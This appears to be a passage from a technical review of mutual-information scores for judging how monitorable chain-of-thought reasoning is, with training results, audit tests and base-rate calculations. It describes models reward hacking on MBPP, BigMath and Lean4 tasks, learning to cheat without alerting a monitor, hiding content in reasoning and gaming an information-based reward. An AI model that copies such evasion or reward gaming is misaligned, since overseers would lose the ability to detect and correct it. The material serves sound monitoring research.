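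The split is useful for diagnosing a bad monitor, but the formula will rarely give a useful number for long outputs, because the information gap covers the output's exact wording. If a monitor's log loss is just 0.01 nats per token higher than the model's own, the gap for a 50-token program is 0.5 nats, and the formula allows any shortfall up to 100 points, even though the monitor may predict accurately that the program will cheat.

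The theory also assumes that Y depends only on the prompt and the output. The output then contains at least as much information about Y as the chain does, so an ideal monitor would do at least as well by reading the output as by reading the chain. Real monitors sometimes do better with the chain because it puts the information in a more usable form. Anwar and colleagues note that their analysis may not apply to properties of the model itself, such as whether it realises that someone is testing it.

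### Three training experiments

Anwar and colleagues then trained models on tasks with a built-in way to cheat:

- **MBPP.** The model writes short Python programs and sees two of the three tests for each. The reward depends only on those two, so a program can earn it by listing their expected answers. The third test exposes such programs.
- **BigMath.** The model solves hard mathematics problems, but the checker accepts any negative number as well as the correct answer. The prompt hints at this.
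- **Lean4.** The model translates mathematical statements into the formal language Lean. It earns the reward if the result compiles, even if the translation is trivial and has lost the original meaning.

The experiments used 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, with another of the same size as the monitor. The first version of the training rewarded only the task. The second also rewarded the model when the monitor saw no cheating, which gave the model an incentive to fool the monitor. The third added a reward for MI between the chain of thought and the output. The fourth replaced the MI reward with an "oracle" reward for chains that led the monitor to the correct verdict, which can only be computed if the correct verdict is known.

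The table gives averages over the last 100 training steps. All figures except MI are percentages. The column "If it never flagged" gives the accuracy of a monitor that approves everything, which is 100% minus the cheating rate.

| Task | Reward | MI per token | Monitor accuracy | If it never flagged | Cheating | Solved properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Task only | 0.002 | 92.5 | 4.3 | 95.7 | 3.3 |
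| | Task + monitor | 0.004 | 28.5 | 28.0 | 72.0 | 25.4 |
| | Task + monitor + MI | 0.030 | 88.9 | 88.1 | 11.9 | 71.2 |
| | Task + monitor + oracle | 0.016 | 94.4 | 94.5 | 5.5 | 79.3 |
| BigMath | Task only | −0.116 | 31.9 | 0.9 | 99.1 | 0.6 |
| | Task + monitor | −0.160 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 96.9 | 1.4 |
| | Task + monitor + MI | 0.069 | 94.3 | 98.7 | 1.3 | 19.0 |
| | Task + monitor + oracle | −0.010 | 94.4 | 99.4 | 0.7 | 25.6 |
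| Lean4 | Task only | 0.019 | 16.0 | 14.9 | 85.1 | 13.6 |
| | Task + monitor | 0.023 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 98.4 | 0.6 |
| | Task + monitor + MI | 0.059 | 51.2 | 74.3 | 25.8 | 23.3 |
| | Task + monitor + oracle | 0.018 | 80.8 | 93.7 | 6.3 | 31.9 |

On BigMath and Lean4, monitor accuracy fell sharply even when training put no pressure on the chain of thought. The models wrote what looked like honest reasoning, then gave an output that exploited the flaw. Rewarding the models for passing the monitor made the problem worse on all three tasks. On MBPP, cheating became less common for about the first 400 steps, until the model learned to cheat without alerting the monitor.

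### Does the score track the monitor?

On MBPP and BigMath, the MI estimate and the monitor's accuracy fell together under monitor pressure, with rank correlations during training of 0.93 and 0.87. On Lean4, the correlation was −0.10. The Lean4 model trained under monitor pressure had a slightly higher MI estimate than one trained with a reward for faithful translations (0.023 against 0.019), but the monitor was right about only 0.8% of its responses, compared with 78.7% of the other model's.

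The two high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each compares one pair of curves, which Anwar and colleagues smoothed and then averaged over three training runs. Any two quantities that drift down during training will have a high rank correlation. Within windows of about 500 steps, the ordinary correlation averaged 0.84 on MBPP but only 0.48 on BigMath.

Monitor accuracy also depends heavily on how often the model cheats. Under monitor pressure, the monitor's accuracy was within about three points of what it would have scored by approving everything, so it had to fall as cheating became more common. The correlation may therefore partly reflect MI falling as cheating rises.

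For the same reason, the high accuracies in the MI runs do not show that the monitor was good at catching the cheating that remained. On BigMath and Lean4, it would have scored higher by approving everything. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, uses a measure that avoids this problem. It multiplies the share of misbehaviour that the monitor flags by the share of good behaviour that it does not flag, so a monitor that approves everything scores zero.

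Anwar and colleagues repeated the Lean4 experiment with Gemma-4-12B. This time the MI estimate did fall under monitor pressure, from 0.027 to 0.003 nats per token, while monitor accuracy dropped from 68% to 2%. The relationship between MI and monitor accuracy, which was weak in the first Lean4 experiment, can therefore differ between models on the same task. A researcher would have to check it for each model before using MI as a warning sign.

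### Mutual information as a reward

The case for MI as a reward is stronger. Adding an MI reward to training under monitor pressure reduced cheating from 72% to 12% on MBPP, from 97% to 1% on BigMath and from 98% to 26% on Lean4. On all three tasks, the models also solved a larger share of problems properly. The MBPP results were similar for three other models and for a different monitor. These results don't depend on accurate MI values, because separate tests or an independent judge measured the cheating.

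The MI reward also made the chains more complete. A language model graded their *coverage*, meaning how much of the reasoning behind the output they contain, from 0 to 4. Compared with monitor pressure alone, the MI reward raised coverage from 1.67 to 2.60 on MBPP and from 0.97 to 2.47 on Lean4, but only from 3.27 to 3.33 on BigMath. Under monitor pressure alone, the BigMath model therefore had high coverage even though it fooled the monitor almost every time, so high coverage doesn't guarantee that a chain is informative about cheating.

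Anwar and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why the reward should help. If training only adds text to the chain, an ideal monitor cannot get worse, in average surprisal, at predicting any attribute of the output. If the MI also rises, the monitor must get better at predicting at least one attribute. That attribute need not be the one a developer cares about, and in practice training may also remove useful text.

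Models trained on the reward solved fewer problems properly than models trained on a flawless task reward: 71% against 78% on MBPP, 19% against 24% on BigMath, and 23% against 34% on Lean4. The reward also has two settings that control its strength, and Anwar and colleagues had to adjust them for different models and tasks. On MBPP with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, a reward that was too weak did not reliably prevent cheating, while one that was too strong led to degenerate responses. The reward needs no labels, but a developer who cannot measure cheating would find it hard to choose the settings.

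### Can a model earn the reward without becoming more open?

A model can raise the score by copying its output into the chain. On MBPP, no chain contained the complete output. On Lean4, 53% of chains did after training with the MI reward, compared with none after training with the flawless reward. Anwar and colleagues interpret these copies as drafts, because they typically begin a little over halfway through the chain and the model sometimes revises them. When they deleted the copied passages, monitor accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points on any task.

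This supports their claim that copying does not explain the monitor's results, but it raises a problem for the score as a measurement. A full draft raises the MI because it makes the output easy to predict, but deleting it made no difference to the monitor. The high Lean4 scores may therefore largely reflect information that the monitor did not use. Recomputing the MI without the drafts would test this.

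They also ran a stress test with GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from OpenAI, on graduate-level science questions. One version of the prompt told the model that the grader rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable. Another described the estimator and how to exploit it.

| Training reward | Prompt | MI per token | Chains with two or more copies of the answer | Judged to be gaming the reward |
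|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Standard | 0.039 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| MI | Standard | 0.051 | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| MI | Mentions predictability | 0.064 | 55.1% | 0.9% |
| MI | Describes the estimator | 0.058 | 26.0% | 1.1% |

Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models rarely game the reward and that the differences in MI between the prompts are not meaningful. A judge model did find few openly stated attempts, and the model may not have been trying to game the reward. But mentioning predictability in the prompt raised the score by 0.013, slightly more than the 0.012 difference between training with the MI reward and training with the task reward under the standard prompt. The share of chains that repeated the answer also rose, from 4% to 55%.

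The most serious failure was in the equation-solving experiment from the previous section, where the run with the highest MI estimate had reasoning the monitor could not read.

Rewarding the score also weakened its relationship with monitor accuracy. The rank correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.35 on MBPP and from 0.87 to 0.04 on BigMath, and was −0.42 on Lean4. This may be partly benign, since accuracy stayed high and had less room to vary. Even so, a developer who has trained a model to raise its MI cannot cite the high MI as evidence that the model is easy to monitor.

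### Repairing chains that have become less informative

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, October 2026) tested MI as the goal of a separate training stage, with no task reward and no feedback from a monitor. It changed the earlier method in two ways. It capped the reward for each prompt's most informative chains, so that training concentrates on the rest. It also penalised the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain, because otherwise the model could raise its MI by giving existing phrases new, private meanings.

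They tried this on an MBPP model that had already learned to cheat without the monitor detecting it. The last column in the table shows OpenAI's measure, calculated from the average rates.

| Further training | Cheating | Cheats flagged | Other responses flagged | OpenAI's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| Reward for longer chains | 64.4% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.04 |
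| MI with both changes | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |
| MI with the penalty only | 25.6% | 47.7% | 13.8% | 0.41 |
| MI with the cap only | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 |

These figures are more convincing than plain accuracy because they separate detection from the amount of cheating. The chains became more useful to the monitor, and length does not explain the improvement, since the reward for longer chains produced chains of almost the same length as the full method's.

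The best version depends on how much harm false alarms do. The version without the penalty scores best on OpenAI's measure. But suppose that 100 of 10,000 responses are cheats. At the rates in the table, that version would flag about 55 cheats and 1,990 innocent responses. The version with both changes would flag about 37 cheats and 386 innocent responses, so it would miss more than 60% of the cheats.

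The same paper reports gains in other settings. After OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had learned to write shorter chains, a combined grade for coverage and clarity on science questions fell. The method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length, though rewarding longer chains did about as well. In a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects, the share of deceptive responses that the monitor caught rose from 40% to 93%. On three safety benchmarks, monitors also became better at predicting whether a response would be safe.

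*Monitorability Is Trainable* distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the chain of thought may lack the information the monitor needs, the monitor may be unable to understand it, or the monitor may understand it and still reach the wrong verdict. MI training addresses only the first. The penalty on private meanings makes the second less likely but does not rule it out. The researchers say further work must establish whether the gains survive continued training and deliberate attempts at evasion.

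### Measuring what the reader can use

One possible remedy for the second failure, mentioned in the previous section, is to compute the MI from the monitor's probabilities instead of the model's own. Anwar and colleagues did not test this in their first paper. Such a score would resemble usable information, with the monitor as the predictor. It would still reward the chain for helping the monitor predict every detail of the output, including variable names and phrasing. A score for the attribute alone would fit the monitor's job better, but it requires labels, as the oracle reward does.

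Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, apply usable information to hidden content in reasoning. (Steganography means concealing a message inside something that looks innocent.) They argue that log-probabilities from different models are hard to compare, because they also reflect differences in style. They therefore measure information by its effect on performance. Both the model and a trusted reader attempt a task with and without the model's chain. If the chain raises the model's accuracy by G_m and the reader's by G_r, the normalised gap is

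1 − G_r / G_m

The normalised gap is 0 if the model and the trusted reader benefit equally from the model's chains of thought, and 1 if only the model benefits. In one test, a model gained 52 percentage points from its own chains and the gap was 0.92, so the trusted reader gained only about four points.

Unlike a comparison with "normal" text, this method doesn't require examples of innocent reasoning, which are hard to certify. In tests where researchers deliberately created hidden content, the gap was near zero when the model and the reader were identical, and it grew as the content became harder for the reader to use. Giving the reader more time to think reduced the gap.

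The size of the gap depends on the task. For the same texts, the gap was close to zero when the task was to work out the answer, but large when the task was to detect remarks by the model that it was being tested. An auditor who checked only the first task would have missed the problem.

The gap also depends on the reader. A weaker reader may gain more from the chain than the model does, simply because it starts from a lower level, which makes the gap negative. A reader from the same family as the model may understand text that other readers cannot. For a model built on GPT-4.1, readers based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than readers based on GPT-5. The method also needs a task on which the chain helps the model. If G_m is zero, the normalised gap is undefined, and if G_m is small, a modest error in either gain can change the result greatly.

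## What should a score pass before an auditor relies on it?

An auditor should rely on a mutual-information (MI) score only if it passes the tests that match her claim and beats methods that take less compute on data unlike the data its developers used. The table lists eight tests, and its last column shows which of the four claims (value, ranking, prediction and cause) require each test.

| Test | Error it catches | Pass condition | Claims |
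|---|---|---|---|
| Known MI | An estimator that fails on data shaped like hidden states | Error bars cover the true value at several levels, including zero | Value, ranking |
| Null control | A score that does not depend on the answer | The real score beats at least 95% of those with shuffled or mismatched answers | All |
| Growing samples | Bias from too little data | Estimates settle, or approach a limit in a straight line | Value, ranking |
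| Bandwidth and layer sweeps | A result that depends on one setting | The same tokens or traces rank highest across a range fixed in advance | All |
| Repeated sampling | Accidents of a single trace | Two halves of the samples give similar rankings | All |
| Simple baselines | A stand-in for token position, frequency, entropy or vector norm | Adding the score improves predictions based on these alone | Ranking, prediction |
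| New distribution | Shortcuts and thresholds that work on only one data set | Catch and false-alarm rates hold with the threshold unchanged | Prediction |
| Interventions | Steps that go with the answer without affecting it | Changing high-scoring steps alters the answer more often than changing steps the baselines pick | Cause |

The null control is the best test to run first because it mostly reuses hidden states or probabilities that the researcher already has, and a score that fails it is not worth testing further. A score used only to forecast an outcome does not need the comparison with known MI.

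### Known values and null controls

The synthetic data must resemble hidden states, because an estimator that succeeds on one kind of data can fail on another. The estimators that Abdelaleem and colleagues tested did well when random networks mapped ten quantities to 500 outputs. When the networks had only ten outputs, every estimate was too low, even with unlimited data.

A researcher can get closer to the real case by adapting Lee and Rhee's method of pairing film reviews. She writes prompts on 16 equally common topics and pairs each prompt's hidden state with that of another prompt on the same topic. The two share only the topic, so the MI is ln 16, or 2.77 nats. Two, four or eight topics give 0.69, 1.39 or 2.08 nats, and random pairing gives zero. Topics are easy to read from a hidden state, so she should also plant a fact that is harder to extract, such as whether the sum of two numbers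 in the prompt is odd.

When a trace has many tokens, some will pass a null control by chance. In a trace of 500 tokens, about 25 will score higher with the real answer than with 95% of the mismatched answers by chance alone. The researcher can correct for this by comparing the highest score in the trace for the real answer with the highest score for each mismatched answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) take a similar precaution in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, where they set the sensitivity of their own measure of step importance so that it finds a change in only 2% of simulated traces where nothing changes.

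Trained estimators and probes need a further control because they can memorise. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, in which they gave each word a random label and trained a probe to predict it. A probe that succeeds must have memorised the labels, so its success at a real task, such as recognising parts of speech, is weak evidence about what the hidden states represent. Hewitt and Liang recommended measuring the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control.

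The equivalent for reasoning is to give each question a random label and attach it to all of that question's chains. If the estimator can predict the label for new chains from the same questions, it is recognising the questions. Putting all of a question's chains in either the training set or the test set removes this shortcut.

### More data, other settings and repeated runs

More data usually makes an estimate more accurate, but not always. When the true MI was 5.5 nats (8 bits), Abdelaleem and colleagues found that SMILE's overestimate grew with the sample size. A version of SMILE whose critic compresses each variable into a probability distribution instead of a fixed vector stayed accurate with about 100 samples or more. When testing larger samples of reasoning, a researcher should add new questions rather than more tokens from the same questions.

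Published results show how much kernel scores depend on bandwidth. Output-probability scores also depend on settings, such as the phrase that prompts the model for its answer. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, who published nine tests for chain-of-thought methods in 2026, measured answer entropy after each sentence using five different phrases, including "So, the answer is:" and "My final answer is:". The average rank correlation between phrases was 0.62. They call the results broadly robust to wording, but that correlation is too low to support claims about individual sentences.

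Reporting the best of several layers inflates the result. Suppose a researcher tests a probe at each of 33 layers on 1,000 examples, half of them positive, and the probe is no better than a coin toss at any layer. If the errors at different layers are independent, the best layer will still score about 53% on average. She should choose the layer on one set of examples and measure its accuracy on another.

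Repeated sampling shows how much of a score is noise. The researcher computes the score from each half of the samples and correlates the results. If the correlation is 0.25, the score from either half cannot be expected to have a correlation above 0.5, the square root of 0.25, with any other quantity. A score this noisy may be good enough for averages but not for judging single traces.

### Predicting success before the reasoning starts

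A score computed during reasoning should predict success better than a method that sees only the question. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to predict from a model's hidden states whether its chain of thought would lead to the right answer. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three sets of mathematics problems. Each network had 10,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, half of them successes, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. As a baseline, they trained the text classifier BERT on the prompt alone. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

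| Model and problems | BERT, before reasoning | Probe, before reasoning | Probe, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, algebra | 53.5 | 60.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama, olympiad | 69.1 | 76.4 | 75.9 |
| Llama, Chinese school exams | 66.2 | 69.1 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, algebra | 60.1 | 64.7 | 80.2 |
| Mistral, olympiad | 68.8 | 71.8 | 75.9 |
| Mistral, Chinese school exams | 65.5 | 67.1 | 71.4 |

The probe beat BERT every time, but the smallest lead, 1.6 points, could be due to chance. Much of the probe's success comes from information that is easy to find in the text, such as signs of a hard question. Afzal and colleagues capped each response at 512 tokens, so the probes may have been partly predicting which solutions would be too long to finish.

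For Llama on olympiad problems, a probe that read the whole chain predicted success no better than one that read only the question. An MI score that predicted success there with 75% accuracy would therefore not be evidence that it had detected anything about the reasoning. A researcher would learn more by checking whether adding the score improves the question-only probe's predictions, or by comparing scores for right and wrong chains on the same question, which keeps difficulty constant.

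Probes can miss information that the hidden states contain. For Llama on the algebra problems, probe accuracy fell from 60.0% before the reasoning to 51.5% after the first tenth of it, although the later hidden states contain at least as much information. A drop in an MI estimate from one point in a chain to the next could likewise be a failure of the estimator rather than a loss of information.

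### Nine tasks for methods that go beyond reading

An auditor can use the nine tasks from Ivanova and colleagues to test a score on new distributions. They chose tasks on which GPT-5.2, monitoring by simply reading the chain, performs poorly on unfamiliar data. The tasks include predicting whether a model is about to stop reasoning, whether it agreed with a user out of sycophancy, and whether it followed a hint. Most labels come from running the model many times. For example, a chain counts as about to stop only if at least 45 of 50 continuations stop within 60 tokens.

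On six of the nine tasks, the best version of the monitor did worse than the best of the alternatives, which were three kinds of probe and a classifier that uses only word frequencies. The largest gap was in predicting when reasoning would stop. The measure for this task was AUC, the chance that a method scores a random positive case above a random negative one. All the probes had an AUC above 0.90 on new data, while the monitors did worse than guessing because they predicted that nearly every chain would stop.

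These results show that an MI score has to beat more than a language model reading the text, but not that probes are better monitors in general. The probes and the word-frequency classifier were trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, while the monitor was given at most a handful. Each task also uses only one model, and Ivanova and colleagues say that most of the tasks do not resemble realistic uses.

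Results on familiar data can easily fail to transfer to new data. For binary tasks, the main measure came from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, and a coin toss scores 0.25 on it. On the hint task, the score of the monitor without examples fell from 0.77 on familiar data to 0.46 on new data, and the score from word frequencies fell from 0.65 to 0.40. On sycophancy, a linear probe scored 0.81 on familiar data but no better than chance on new data. Its AUC fell less, so it could still partly rank the cases, but the threshold no longer separated them. An auditor should therefore fix the threshold before testing on new data.

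Scores measured in nats are especially prone to this problem. Average answer entropy was about 0.03 nats on one set of questions and 0.45 on another. The best probe for estimating it explained 42% of the variance on familiar data, but on new data it typically did worse than always guessing the average. A threshold for MI could fail in the same way, because the typical MI between chain and answer also varies across question sets.

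The hint task shows how simple shortcuts can be. When the hint could point to a wrong answer, monitors had an AUC above 0.96, because they could often detect hint-following by checking whether the answer was wrong. Ivanova and colleagues then removed this shortcut by making every hint correct. Where longer chains were more likely to be positive, they also matched cases by length. Without this matching, an MI score that rises with length would have looked useful.

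### Agreement with interventions

Du and colleagues measured which steps matter by resampling. They cut a chain just before a step and had the model finish it 50 times, then did the same with the step included. The step's importance is the change in how often the model reaches its original answer. They call a step consequential if that frequency very probably changes by more than ten percentage points. With only 50 runs each with and without the step, a single comparison can have a standard error of ten points, so they looked for lasting shifts across the whole chain.

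In solutions to mathematics problems by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, only about 2% of steps were consequential. Two steps in one geometry solution begin "Alternatively, maybe". In the first, the model rechecks the problem set-up, and the chance of its final answer stays the same. In the other, it finds a mistake in a point's coordinates, and the chance rises from about 52% to 94%. A score that gives every "Maybe" the same value would not distinguish these steps. Still, in correct solutions, steps expressing uncertainty were among the most likely to be consequential, which partly supports Qian and colleagues' emphasis on such words.

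Du and colleagues then tested whether a language model could find the consequential steps by reading the text. Even the best model not trained for the task scored only a ninth of the noise ceiling, the highest score that the uncertainty in the labels allows. Models trained for the task did better, but mainly on solutions with wrong answers. Of the top 0.5% of steps in their rankings, 55% to 60% were consequential when the solution's answer was wrong, which is close to the ceiling. When the answer was correct, only 8% to 16% were, although the ceiling was 72%.

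A score based on hidden states could therefore improve most on text-based methods when the solutions are correct. If 30% of its top-ranked steps were consequential, that would be about twice the rate of the best text-based method.

An auditor has to decide in advance whether relative or absolute changes in probability count. The step that raised the probability from 52% to 94% has an information gain of ln(0.94/0.52) = 0.59 nats. A step that raises it from 1% to 10% gains 2.30 nats, almost four times as much, but a change of only nine percentage points is not consequential by Du and colleagues' definition.

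A step's measured importance also depends on the type of intervention. Under resampling, a calculation has no importance if the model would redo it when it is missing, even though the solution needs it. Deleting text measures something different. In one task from Ivanova and colleagues, a method picks which earlier sentences to keep, and the result is the shift in the model's answer probabilities when the rest are deleted. Depending on the sentence, dropping just one could matter as much as dropping 95% of the reasoning, and no method was particularly good at choosing. Auditors could use this task directly to test an MI score meant to find important steps.

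Du and colleagues also describe a case where the score should fall. Qwen3-1.7B judged 100 moral dilemmas with and without a cue suggesting the answer. At least one step was consequential in 58% of responses without the cue and 15% with it. The cue often fixed the answer before the reasoning began. In those cases the MI between the chain and the answer should be close to zero, so a score that stayed high would be measuring something other than MI.

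### When one trace in 1,000 is bad

Suppose a flag based on an MI score catches 80% of bad traces and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. Among 100,000 traces, 100 are bad. The flag catches 80 of them, but it also marks 4,995 good traces, so only 80 of 5,075 flags, or 1.6%, are correct. The same flag looks much better when bad traces are common:

| Share of traces that are bad | Bad traces flagged | Good traces flagged | Flags that are correct |
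|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

The flag scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 on OpenAI's measure in every row, about the same as the best monitors on familiar data in the hint task. The measure does not depend on how common bad traces are, so an auditor also needs the base rate.

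Base rates of cheating vary widely. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that three open models cheated in 50% to 96% of their attempts at three benchmarks for AI agents. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, built probes that caught cheating that chain-of-thought monitors had missed. But even a mediocre flag is usually right when cheating is that common, so the result is little evidence of how well the probes would work on a model that cheats once in 1,000 attempts.

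For half of the flags to be correct when one trace in 1,000 is bad, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.08%. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,700 good traces, even if the score flags none of them. The catch rate is also hard to measure, because bad traces are scarce. If the score flags 16 of 20 bad traces, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 58% to 92%.

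### Judging one trace or comparing two models

Judging single traces requires a much better score than comparing whole models. If scores follow a normal distribution, catching 80% of bad traces while wrongly flagging 5% of good ones requires the average scores of the two groups to be 2.5 standard deviations apart. If the gap is only 0.1 standard deviations, the same false-alarm rate allows the score to catch about 6% of bad traces, compared with 5% for flagging at random.

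Random errors average out over many traces, so an auditor who scores about 1,600 traces from each of two models has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.1 standard deviations between their mean scores at the usual 5% significance level.

A score used to judge individual traces also has to be stable when the researcher resamples the comparison chains, and accurate for unusual traces, since the threshold lies far from the average. The lower and upper scores computed from output probabilities bracket the true MI only on average, so they may not bracket the true value for a single trace.

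A bias that differs between models can skew a comparison of them, and more data does not remove it. One model may write longer outputs or have larger hidden states, and either difference may affect the score. The auditor should run the known-MI tests and null controls on each model separately and check that the errors are similar.

### What OpenAI uses

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers of internal monitoring: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation. People then respond to what the system finds. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has red teams try to defeat it.

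In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) named three broader approaches: fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two indirect measures of how easy a model is to monitor: how well it reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what it writes in one. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable.

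OpenAI does not name MI among the layers, approaches or measures in these three publications, although an MI score could be an input to one of them. Activation probes serve a similar purpose to scores computed from hidden states, so such a score would have to outperform them.

### The case for a cheap first filter

A score can be a useful filter even if most of its flags are wrong, as long as a more accurate reviewer checks them. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of the bad traces it reads and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. The table compares three ways of checking 100,000 traces, 100 of them bad, assuming that the filter and the reviewer make independent mistakes.

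| Method | Traces reviewed | Bad traces caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 100,000 | 90 | 999 |
| Review what the score flags | 5,075 | 72 | 50 |
| Review a random sample | 5,075 | 5 | 51 |

The filter cuts the reviewer's work to a twentieth and removes most of the false alarms, but misses 18 bad traces. With the same amount of reviewing, it finds about 16 times as many bad traces as random sampling. If the reviewer also tends to misjudge the good traces that the score wrongly flags, there will be more false alarms than the table shows.

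Ivanova and colleagues found some evidence that a simple score can work as a filter. A baseline that used only the entropy of the model's answer during its reasoning reached an AUC of 0.83 on sycophancy, competitive with their best methods. But they regard this as a shortcut, because the entropy may reflect only the model's uncertainty. On another task, identifying reasoning chains that lead to an answer the model rarely gives, an entropy-based classifier did no better than chance. An auditor would therefore have to test the filter separately for each kind of misconduct.

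MI scores are not always practical to compute, either. The kernel score requires the correct answer, so an auditor cannot use it to filter traces from ordinary use. Anwar and colleagues' score requires 15 further chains for each trace scored, which may cost more than having a reviewer read the trace. A probe takes far less compute to run because the model has already computed the hidden states. The main advantage of an output-probability score is that it requires no labelled examples. It can also add fairly little compute during reinforcement learning, because many training methods already generate a group of responses to each prompt.

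Bad traces that a filter misses are hard to find later. In the example, 20 of the 94,925 traces that the score did not flag are bad, so a random check of 1,000 of those traces would find 0.2 bad ones on average. The developer therefore has to measure the catch rate on planted cases, such as simulated attacks.

A safer use of the score is to decide which tasks need more than chain-of-thought monitoring. A developer could compute it for many kinds of task and add other checks, such as activation probes, to those with the lowest scores. High-scoring tasks would keep their existing monitoring, since high mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for a chain of thought to reveal misconduct. An error in the score would then put some of the added checks on the wrong tasks, but it would not exempt any trace from review.
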